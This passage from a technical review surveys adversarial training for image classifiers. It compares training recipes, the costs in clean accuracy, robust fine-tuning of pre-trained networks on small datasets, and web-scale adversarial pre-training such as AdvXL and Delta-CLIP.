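For ConvNeXt, the recipes of Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues give similar robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues lead by 1.7 points at the B size and 0.4 at the L size, and trail by 0.7 at the S size. They also used a ConvStem, so these differences do not isolate the effect of pre-training. They apparently trained their ConvNeXt-S for 50 epochs, with 150 adversarial passes against 1,200 for Liu and colleagues. The shorter schedule reduced its robust accuracy only slightly, though its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

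The difference is much larger for vision transformers, at about six points for both sizes. For ViT-S, the ConvStem can account for most of it, because it added 4.1 points in Singh and colleagues' own 300-epoch runs. For ViT-B, it added only 2.6 points at 50 epochs. Random starting weights are unlikely to explain the rest, since Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal reached about 54% with a plain ViT-B trained from scratch. They used stochastic depth and a weight decay of 0.3, while Liu and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on Swin-S, with no weight decay. A ViT-B may need more regularisation than a Swin.

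The ResNets of Liu and colleagues also did poorly. With much the same augmentation but a different optimiser and only 95 epochs, their ResNet-50 reached 34.1%, compared with 36.9% for an older public ResNet-50 on the same images. Their Wide ResNet-50 scored 2.4 points lower than its older counterpart.

The light recipe's XCiTs now lag well behind, and heavy augmentation is only part of the reason. Before Liu and colleagues added any of the ingredients in their ablation, Swin-S already had a robust accuracy of 48.7%, 1.7 points above the similarly sized XCiT-M12. The network, the longer schedule or the stronger training attack must account for that part of the lead. The ingredients added the other 6.9 points.

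### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust model's clean accuracy means more beside that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. Its results depend heavily on the choice of ordinary model:

| Ordinary model used for comparison | Average shortfall of the robust models |
|---|---|
| The same or closest standard architecture | 8.5 points |
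| The median published classifier (82.6%) | 9.5 points |
| The best published classifier (91.0%) | 17.9 points |

The first row comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost through adversarial training itself. The last row also reflects other advantages of the best classifier, CoCa, which learned from images and text and has a different architecture. Even the first row is approximate, because the ordinary accuracies come from other groups' training runs and the comparison treats a network with a ConvStem as its standard version.

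In their benchmark comparison, Liu and colleagues found similar but slightly smaller drops in clean accuracy for modern networks. On the full validation set, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 83.4% to 76.8% for Swin-B, from 83.8% to 77.1% for ConvNeXt-B, and from 75.9% to 66.1% for ResNet-50. ViT-B lost only 2.4 points, but mainly because the ordinary version was weak, at 75.8%. The adversarially trained ViT-B was 11.2 points below a ViT-B with ImageNet-21k pre-training, which reached 84.6%.

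In *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rises from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 72.6% in 2022 and 77.4% in 2024. Part of this rise comes from replacing ResNets with architectures that are also more accurate in ordinary training, so it overstates how much less clean accuracy models now lose when they are made robust. Better recipes also contributed, since the ingredients in the Swin-S ablation improved robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

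The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the best ordinary classifier. The top-ranked model, MeanSparse Swin-L, modifies the already trained Swin-L of Liu and colleagues and has a clean accuracy of 78.8%. *VanillaBench* gives its robust accuracy as 62.1%, but *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* lists 58.9% at the same clean accuracy, so its lead over other models is uncertain.

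Clean accuracy also doesn't measure losses on unusual images. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten test sets, seven of which contain images unlike the training data, such as sketches, corrupted pictures and objects seen from odd angles. Adversarial training lowered this average from 46.7% to 42.0% for Swin-B and from 49.3% to 42.9% for ConvNeXt-B. It raised accuracy on some sets with altered styles, including sketches, but lowered it on corrupted pictures and unfamiliar viewpoints.

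## Fine-tuning pre-trained models for robustness on smaller datasets

On ImageNet, clean pre-training mainly saved time, and its advantage shrank as adversarial training got longer. Pre-training can help more on smaller datasets, because a network cannot learn everything it needs from a few thousand images. Most experiments find a gain, but its size depends on whether the pre-training was clean or adversarial, and fine-tuning can erase much of what the network learned in pre-training.

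### Early gains on CIFAR-10

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) introduced adversarial pre-training in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a WRN-28-10 adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially for only five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Non-adversarial pre-training gave no substantial robustness.

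The gain on CIFAR-10 looks smaller when compared with later baselines. The network without pre-training classified all its attacked training images correctly, so it had overfitted badly. Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% robust accuracy with the same architecture and no pre-training, just by stopping training early, though they tested with ten attack steps instead of 20. Five epochs of fine-tuning leave little time for robust overfitting, which probably explains part of the 11.6-point gain.

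A year later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested pre-training on CIFAR-10's own images, with no extra data and no labels. The network learned to find the right patch for a hidden part of a picture (Selfie), to recognise how far a picture had been turned (Rotation), or to work out the order of shuffled pieces (Jigsaw). They then copied the weights of the first three blocks into a ResNet-50 and gave it ordinary adversarial training with labels. Without pre-training, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 47.22%.

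| Pre-training task | Robust accuracy after clean pre-training | Robust accuracy after adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 50.42% | 51.05% |
| Rotation | 50.95% | 50.40% |
| Jigsaw | 50.94% | 49.61% |

Chen and colleagues presented this as a success for adversarial pre-training, but clean pre-training did just as well on average. Both kinds also shortened adversarial fine-tuning from 99 epochs to between 45 and 60. Robust overfitting may again have inflated the gain, because the last learning rate drop came at epoch 50 and Chen and colleagues picked each model by its clean accuracy, which does not show when robust accuracy starts to fall.

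The robustness from adversarial pre-training did not survive on its own. When the whole network had ordinary fine-tuning afterwards, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

### Clean weights for vision transformers

Pre-training matters far more for vision transformers. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* compared starting a ViT-B from random weights with starting it from weights pre-trained on clean ImageNet data. Both were then trained on CIFAR-10, with 4×4 patches to suit the small images. Pre-training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. The network that started from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was underfitting, whereas Rice and colleagues had seen overfitting in convolutional networks.

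Weights from the larger ImageNet-21k did no better than those from ordinary ImageNet, and even slightly worse. The pattern was the same on Imagenette.

Even the pre-trained ViT-B needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update. Without it, the gradients exploded at the start of training and the network ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

CutMix and MixUp, alone or together, improved the robust accuracy of the pre-trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging, whereas RandAugment lowered it. The gain was small. The ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.33% before *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* adopted CutMix and MixUp as standard and 49.06% afterwards, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.53% to 83.16%. Doubling the schedule to 80 epochs had not helped these networks, but those runs used only light augmentation, so longer training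 might still help when combined with CutMix and MixUp.

Adversarial pre-training seems to help more than clean pre-training here. The XCiT-S12 of Debenedetti and colleagues, pre-trained adversarially on ImageNet, reached 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49% for the ViT-B with clean pre-training, though the two are different transformers.

### Why fine-tuning from clean weights can fail

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of ten easily distinguished classes. Many datasets have far fewer images and classes that are much harder to tell apart, such as 196 models of car or 100 variants of aircraft. On these datasets, adversarial fine-tuning that starts from weights pre-trained on clean images can fail almost completely.

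In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared weights from clean and adversarial ImageNet pre-training for a ViT-B and a Swin-B, on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, which has 257 categories of everyday objects. They fine-tuned the networks adversarially with ε = 8/255, either in full or with most of the weights frozen. Adversarial weights gave higher robust accuracy every time. From clean weights, every method that trained only a small part of the network stayed below 20% on Caltech256, and training the last layer alone gave less than 5% on both datasets, since frozen features that an attacker can change at will are of little use to the layer above them. CLIP weights did no better than clean ImageNet weights.

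Nearly all public weights, however, come from non-adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a way to use them. They first compared the clean accuracy of adversarial and ordinary fine-tuning for a Swin-B and a ViT-B on five datasets. At ε = 1/255, a very mild perturbation budget, adversarial fine-tuning already lowered clean accuracy by as much as 14 points. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10 points, and on the hardest datasets the networks learned almost nothing.

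In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy starts to rise in the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with ε = 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256, until epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and until after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. The longer this delay, the lower the final accuracy, with an absolute correlation above 0.9.

Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the attack distorts useful features before the network has learned the new task. Once learning begins, few epochs remain and the learning rate has already fallen far. The correlation between a late start and a poor result does not prove that one causes the other, because a hard dataset could cause both. A better test is to remove the delay and see whether accuracy recovers.

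### ε-scheduling

Their method, ε-scheduling, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and brings in the attack gradually. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget in epoch t is

- ε(t) = 0 when t < T₁
- ε(t) = ε_g · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) when T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε(t) = ε_g when t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for all 50-epoch runs. With a target of 4/255, for example, epoch 22 uses a budget of 1.6/255. The ε warm-up of Debenedetti and colleagues started immediately and finished within 10 or 20 epochs. The training attack has seven steps, so 50 epochs at a fixed budget take 400 passes per image. The new schedule takes about 316 if the trainer skips the attack while ε is zero.

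To judge the results, Ngnawé and colleagues proposed a metric called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

expected robustness = (1/ε_g) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_g

In practice they measure accuracy at every whole multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. If a network scores 80%, 74%, 65%, 53% and 40% at budgets from 0 to 4/255 (invented numbers), its expected robustness is 63%.

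They tested six clean pre-trained networks on five datasets, with a ten-step APGD attack. These are the results for Swin-B at 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, schedule | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, schedule | Expected, fixed ε | Expected, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 6.1% | 53.8% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 66.4% |
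| CUB (bird species) | 72.3% | 82.3% | 41.9% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| Caltech256 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 44.2% | 48.5% |

The schedule made the failed runs succeed. Where a fixed budget already worked, it raised clean accuracy a lot and lowered robust accuracy a little. At 4/255, it raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset but lowered robust accuracy in nine. At 8/255, where a fixed budget usually failed, it raised robust accuracy in 27 of the 30. AutoAttack gave nearly the same results in the cases checked, with a robust accuracy of 42.0% instead of 43.2% for the Swin-B on Cars.

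Expected robustness favours the schedule because it includes accuracy at smaller budgets, whereas an attacker who can change pixels by 4/255 will normally do so. For users concerned with such attacks, the schedule was a poor choice on Stanford Dogs, where it lowered the robust accuracy of all four networks pre-trained on labelled images.

The exact timing matters too. With the Swin-B on Cars, switching abruptly from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12 made training collapse to 1.9% clean accuracy. Starting the increase at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 gave 48.6% robust accuracy, 5.4 points more than the standard setting, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. A schedule tuned to each dataset could therefore probably give more robustness than the published results show.

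Ngnawé and colleagues also applied the schedule to the adversarially pre-trained networks that Liu and colleagues had released. The next table gives the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B at 4/255.

| Starting weights | Budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | Fixed | 4.5% | 61.5% | 43.2% |
| Clean ImageNet | Schedule | 38.0% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
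| CLIP | Fixed | 2.5% | 42.1% | 1.6% |
| CLIP | Schedule | 50.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial ImageNet | Fixed | 62.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Adversarial ImageNet | Schedule | 49.7% | 66.9% | 63.9% |

Adversarial weights worked best with a fixed budget. The schedule harmed them, presumably because their robustness decayed during the 12 epochs without an attack, just as robustness had disappeared completely in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Adversarial weights also remained well ahead of clean ImageNet weights on all three datasets, with a lead of 24 points on Aircraft.

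The schedule made the largest difference for CLIP weights. With a fixed budget they were useless on Cars, but with the schedule they gave the best result in the table, ahead even of the adversarial weights. Liu and colleagues attributed the poor performance of CLIP weights on ImageNet to the link between CLIP's image features and text. The recovery on Cars suggests a simpler explanation, which is that full-strength attacks destroyed good features in the first epochs.

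### A comparison of 40 pre-trained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which shares several authors with the ε-scheduling study, tests a much wider range of pre-trained networks. It combines 40 networks with two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning: the whole network for 50 epochs, the whole network for five epochs, or the last layer alone for 50. Across six small datasets, this gives 1,440 configurations. The datasets show everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and land use seen from above.

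Training always used a ten-step APGD attack with ε = 4/255. Each network was tested on five kinds of image: unaltered images, images attacked by AutoAttack under each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, and images with common defects such as blur, noise or snow. The total score is the sum of these five accuracies across the six datasets, so the maximum is 30. The highest-scoring model, a ConvNeXt-B with clean weights from ImageNet-21k and the TRADES loss, scored 19.8, an average accuracy of 66%.

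With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network came first on every dataset. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, which mixes convolutions with attention, came second and third overall, and the best network with adversarial pre-training came ninth. When fine-tuning was limited to five epochs or to the last layer, networks with adversarial pre-training took the first three places, but their scores were much lower than the best scores with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The winner there scored 61% more than the best network with five epochs.

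At first sight this contradicts both Hua and colleagues and Ngnawé and colleagues, who found adversarial weights clearly better. Several differences could explain it:

- The total score counts clean accuracy and resistance to blur and noise as much as accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.
- Only five of the 40 networks had adversarial pre-training, all of it on ordinary ImageNet, while the winner had learned from about eleven times as many images.
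- Each configuration had its own tuned settings, with separate learning rates for the last layer and the rest of the network.
- TRADES includes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, so a network can start learning the task even while the attack defeats it.

The last point might matter most, because it would address the delay that ε-scheduling was designed to remove. TRADES had a clear advantage for large networks and convolutional ones. But the benchmark did not record when each network began to learn, and nobody seems to have compared TRADES directly with ε-scheduling.

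The benchmark also tested whether a more limited training run can predict the outcome of 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Training only the last layer for 50 epochs predicted the ranking of the networks better than five epochs of full fine-tuning did, especially with TRADES. Last-layer training updates far fewer weights but saves little time, because every epoch still needs the full attack.

### Robust linear initialisation

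A pre-trained network needs a new last layer for each dataset because the classes differ. This layer normally starts with random weights, so in the first steps of full fine-tuning it passes more or less arbitrary gradients to the earlier layers, which may damage features that took a long time to learn.

Hua and colleagues looked for such damage in adversarially pre-trained networks. They used ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech256, so any robustness had to come from pre-training. Training only the last layer preserved at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method, with similar clean accuracy. With adversarial fine-tuning, last-layer training also gave the best robust accuracy on this dataset. It did badly on CIFAR-10, probably because the small, blurry images differ too much from ImageNet for the frozen features to suit them.

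Their method, robust linear initialisation (RoLI), combines the two approaches.

1. Start from a network with adversarial pre-training and add a new last layer.
2. Freeze everything else and train that layer adversarially.
3. Unfreeze the network and continue with adversarial fine-tuning.

Across five datasets, RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 compared with a randomly initialized last layer. It requires adversarial pre-training because its second step barely works on features learned by standard pre-training.

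The extra step is slow because the attack takes up most of the time in adversarial training. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed 40 epochs on Caltech256 with a Swin-B and a seven-step attack. Full fine-tuning took 13.5 hours, and training only the last layer took 12.0. A first stage with as many epochs as the second would therefore nearly double RoLI's training time.

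### Contrastive fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP can classify images from a dataset it has never trained on. It turns the image and the name of each class into vectors, and chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image's. But AutoAttack with ε = 1/255 reduced the average accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 over 14 datasets from 62.0% to 0.05%. Researchers aim to make CLIP robust by training it on one large dataset, and to have that robustness carry over to all the others without further training.

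The standard method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image half of CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures with their class labels. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this departs too far from how CLIP learned in the first place. Their alternative, AdvFLYP, uses a million images with captions from the web, about as many pictures as ImageNet has. Let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of N pairs. The loss is CLIP's own contrastive loss,

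L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption closer to its own image than to the others. A two-step attack alters all the images in the batch together to raise this loss, and the image half of CLIP then learns to lower it. The text half stays frozen.

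The full version adds two penalties. One keeps the image vectors close to those of the original CLIP and to those of the unattacked images, and the other does the same for the matching probabilities. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, at ε = 1/255. PMG-AFT extends TeCoA by also tying the network to the original CLIP.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
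| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Without its penalties, AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by almost three points in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and adding the penalties raised accuracy under attack by nearly three more. Used alone, the penalty on image vectors mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose to 57.5%, while the penalty on probabilities mainly improved robustness. Xing and colleagues also used the contrastive loss on ImageNet images with captions written by another model. This improved on earlier methods, but by less than training on web images did, so both the data and the loss seem to contribute.

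AdvFLYP's robustness is slight by the standards of the field. At ε = 4/255, the usual budget on ImageNet, it kept an average accuracy of about 4% under AutoAttack, though training had used only 1/255. The same experiments show that plain PGD can overstate robustness. Another method, TGA-ZSR, kept 37.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

### Diffusion models as frozen backbones

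Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so their features might resist small perturbations without any adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the features. On ImageNet, the simplest classifier's accuracy was 61.9% on clean images and 46.3% under a ten-step PGD attack.

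The evaluation is too inconsistent to rely on. On CIFAR-10, one of the classifiers scored slightly higher under ten-step PGD than on clean images (77.35% against 77.00%), yet fell to 49% under 20 steps and to 5% under AutoAttack. The ten-step attack evidently had no effect there, and the ImageNet result relies on that attack alone. Another classifier scored 56% under AutoAttack but 44% under APGD alone, which should be impossible if both attacks had the same settings, because AutoAttack includes APGD. The random noise probably makes the gradient unreliable, which would explain the erratic results. Yagoda and colleagues describe the method as a low-compute alternative that is less accurate than adversarially trained networks.

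### What decides whether pre-training helps

A close match between the pre-training and fine-tuning datasets helps but is not essential. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from adversarial pre-training, a smaller Wide ResNet lost only about one point of robust accuracy. Pre-training on photographs in general evidently mattered more than pre-training on the same kinds of object. The match may matter more for finer distinctions. CLIP weights beat adversarial ImageNet weights on Cars, perhaps because web captions often name the model of a car, but were 14 points behind on Caltech256, whose everyday objects resemble ImageNet's. The robust versions of CLIP follow the same pattern. Under PGD, PMG-AFT scored 39.4% and AdvFLYP 31.2% on ImageNet, which was PMG-AFT's training set, but PMG-AFT averaged 19.7% and AdvFLYP 20.6% on four related datasets with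 different kinds of picture.

Pre-training also makes adversarial training easier to carry out, even when it adds no new information. Chen and colleagues gained about three points by pre-training on CIFAR-10's own images, and the ViT-B that started from random weights could not fit its training set. One-step FGSM training often breaks down at 8/255 when it starts from random weights, but Zhao and Bagchi found that it stayed stable at 4/255 and 8/255 when it started from adversarially pre-trained weights. Its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 and 1.39 points lower, respectively, than that of seven-step PGD, and it took a quarter of the time. Full fine-tuning broke down only at much larger budgets, and training the last layer alone was still stable at 32/255. This advantage should shrink when data and time are plentiful, which fits the small benefit of clean pre-training in long ImageNet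 runs.

On small datasets, losing pre-trained features seems to matter most. The clean ConvNeXt-B went from 4.5% to 38.0% robust accuracy on Aircraft when only the timing of the attack changed, so a poor match with ImageNet cannot explain the original failure. Easier optimisation could be part of the reason, since a network that keeps its features also has less to learn. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how far the features move during fine-tuning, with and without the schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues tracked only loss and accuracy, and leave open whether the delay is the sole cause of poor transfer.

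## Adversarial pre-training on web-scale data

Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet improves robustness on smaller datasets. Improving robustness on ImageNet itself in the same way requires pre-training on a much larger collection of images, which takes an extreme amount of compute with the usual recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute enough to train on more than a billion images. Its largest network, a ViT with one billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 11.4 points above the best earlier model in the paper's comparison.

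### Small images first, stronger attacks later

The AdvXL method trains a network adversarially in two stages. The longer first stage uses shrunken images, 112×112 pixels by default, and a one-step PGD attack. The second stage uses 224×224 images and a three-step attack. Because a ViT's patches have a fixed size, halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter as many patches and cuts the computation to about a quarter.

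Wang and colleagues compared shrinking the images with hiding some of the patches, using a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, with 200 epochs of pre-training. Every run in the table includes the second stage, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, not AutoAttack.

| Images in pre-training | Pre-training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224×224 | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
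| Shrunk to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking worked best, probably because a small picture still shows the whole object.

The number of attack steps in pre-training hardly affected final robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. Clean accuracy was highest with one step. In the second stage, using one step instead of three lowered robust accuracy from 52.5% to 50.6%.

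Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. One-step fine-tuning at full image size raised it to 50.6%, so most of the recovery came from the larger images and only about two points from the stronger attack. These results also temper the concern that one-step attacks are too weak for heavily augmented transformers, since a short period of stronger training was enough to make a ViT robust after 200 epochs of one-step training.

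### What the two stages save

Wang and colleagues estimate that using 112×112 images saves 75% of the compute, but this covers only pre-training. Pre-training takes 400 passes per image at a quarter of the usual compute, equivalent to 100 full-size passes. Fine-tuning adds 120 if it lasts 30 epochs, as their image counts imply, though they give 20 elsewhere. The total is then 220, against 520 with full-size images throughout, so the overall saving is about 58%. The recipe is still efficient, since Liu and colleagues used 1,200 passes for a ViT-B with about the same robustness (52.2% under 100-step PGD).

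The saving in computation is larger for the biggest networks, because their pre-training used even smaller images. The one-billion-weight ViT-g saw 5.12 billion images at 84×84 pixels with a two-step attack, then 38.4 million at 224×224 with three steps, then 6.4 million at 336×336. This took about 12 times as much computation as the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times more computation than this. That figure is consistent with a count of pixels and passes for training at 336×336 from start to finish. Compared with training at 224×224, the saving is about ninefold.

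### Learning from captions

ImageNet-21k has class labels, but the two web collections, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, have only captions. For these, AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss, and the attack changes the images so that they match the wrong captions. The text encoder comes from an earlier, non-adversarial CLIP training run and stays frozen, while the image encoder is trained from scratch. The size of the text encoder made little difference, as the three sizes tested gave 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3%. In the second stage, AdvXL fine-tunes the image encoder adversarially on ordinary ImageNet.

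### Model size, data and schedule

The next table shows how robustness changed with scale, again measured under 20-step PGD. "Images seen" counts repeats during pre-training, so 256 million is 200 passes through ImageNet or about 20 through ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Pre-training data | Images seen | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
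| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A larger network helped substantially only when it had enough data. On ImageNet, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet-21k, the same change added 2.2 points.

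More varied data improved ViT-L by 1.4 points with the number of images seen held fixed, and tripling that number added another 2.2 points. By contrast, clean pre-training on ImageNet-21k brought no lasting gain in robustness in Liu and colleagues' long training runs. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that extra images are more useful when the network trains on adversarially perturbed versions of them.

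The largest gains are the hardest to attribute to a single cause. ViT-H gained 7.7 points between its last two rows in the table, but it also saw 6.5 times as many images and learned from captions instead of labels. Wang and colleagues think the variety of the data explains the gain, because longer training on ImageNet alone had brought diminishing returns in early experiments, for which they give no figures. Training a ViT-H on ImageNet-21k for 5.12 billion images would separate the effect of longer training from that of the change of data. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

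Scale also changed which architecture did best. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B on ImageNet, with 54.2% robust accuracy against 52.5%. With LAION-400M, however, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L only 58.5%. ViT-L is the larger network, which may explain part of its lead. Swin Transformers did not work with the shrunken images, because their last layers had fewer positions than a single attention window.

### Augmentation in AdvXL

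On ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, AdvXL uses RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, together with weight decay and stochastic depth. For the web collections, Wang and colleagues follow an existing recipe for efficient CLIP training and do not list the augmentations. They did not test any of these methods separately or compare them with light augmentation. AdvXL therefore shows that a model can achieve very good results with heavy augmentation, but not that the augmentation contributes to them. A network that sees a billion different images only about four times each has little opportunity to memorise them, so augmentation may matter less in the first stage than in the ImageNet fine-tuning.

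### Attacks of a kind not used in training

The networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested them under AutoAttack with the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets that Singh and colleagues used. A dash means no result was available.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem (Singh and colleagues) | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, tested at 320×320 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
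| Swin-L (Liu and colleagues) | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

In the first two rows, enlarging the test images alone raised the ConvNeXt's ℓ1 robustness by 11.6 points. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image, so the attacker can change each pixel less when there are more of them. AdvXL's last training stage used 336×336 images, so the second row is the fairer comparison. ViT-g still leads the ConvNeXt in that row by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1.

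### Web-scale pre-training without attacks

Ordinary pre-training on web images does not produce robustness comparable to that from adversarial pre-training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, with TeCoA and FARE, two versions that others had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. FARE keeps the features of attacked images close to CLIP's original features. Their own model, ΔCLIP, was trained adversarially on DataComp-1B from the start, in three stages of increasing image size and attack strength. None of the models had task-specific training on Stanford Cars, and ΔCLIP was not trained on labelled ImageNet data either.

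| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

Robust accuracy here is measured against AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at ε = 4/255, on 1,000 images per dataset. Ordinary CLIP had 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning gave it some robustness on ImageNet but much less on Cars, where it also reduced clean accuracy. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. ΔCLIP kept nearly all its accuracy on Cars under attack, but its robust accuracy on satellite images was only 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%. ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on more data than the other models, so adversarial pre-training may not explain its whole lead.

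One missing experiment would follow clean pre-training on DataComp-1B with AdvXL's adversarial stage on ImageNet. In the closest evidence, a ViT-B that Liu and colleagues initialized with CLIP weights ended up less robust than one initialized with random weights, though ε-scheduling might have prevented this.

Adversarially pre-trained features are also useful beyond classification. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, put AdvXL's networks into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Under attack at 4/255, the score on the COCO dataset was 76.6 with AdvXL's ViT-g, 35.1 with FARE and 3.6 with ordinary CLIP. On unaltered pictures, ViT-g scored 110.4, below FARE's 117.3 and CLIP's 126.5.

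In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested which robust networks suit multimodal models. They learned a linear map from each network's features to CLIP's, then tested classification through CLIP's text model. AdvXL's networks stayed robust, while those trained adversarially only on ImageNet lost much of their robustness. They attribute this difference to learning from images and text together, not to scale alone. However, every network they tested with large-scale adversarial pre-training had also learned from captions. AdvXL's ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21k would be a useful control, since it was trained on more data than the ImageNet networks but without text.

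### The study of 36 vision models

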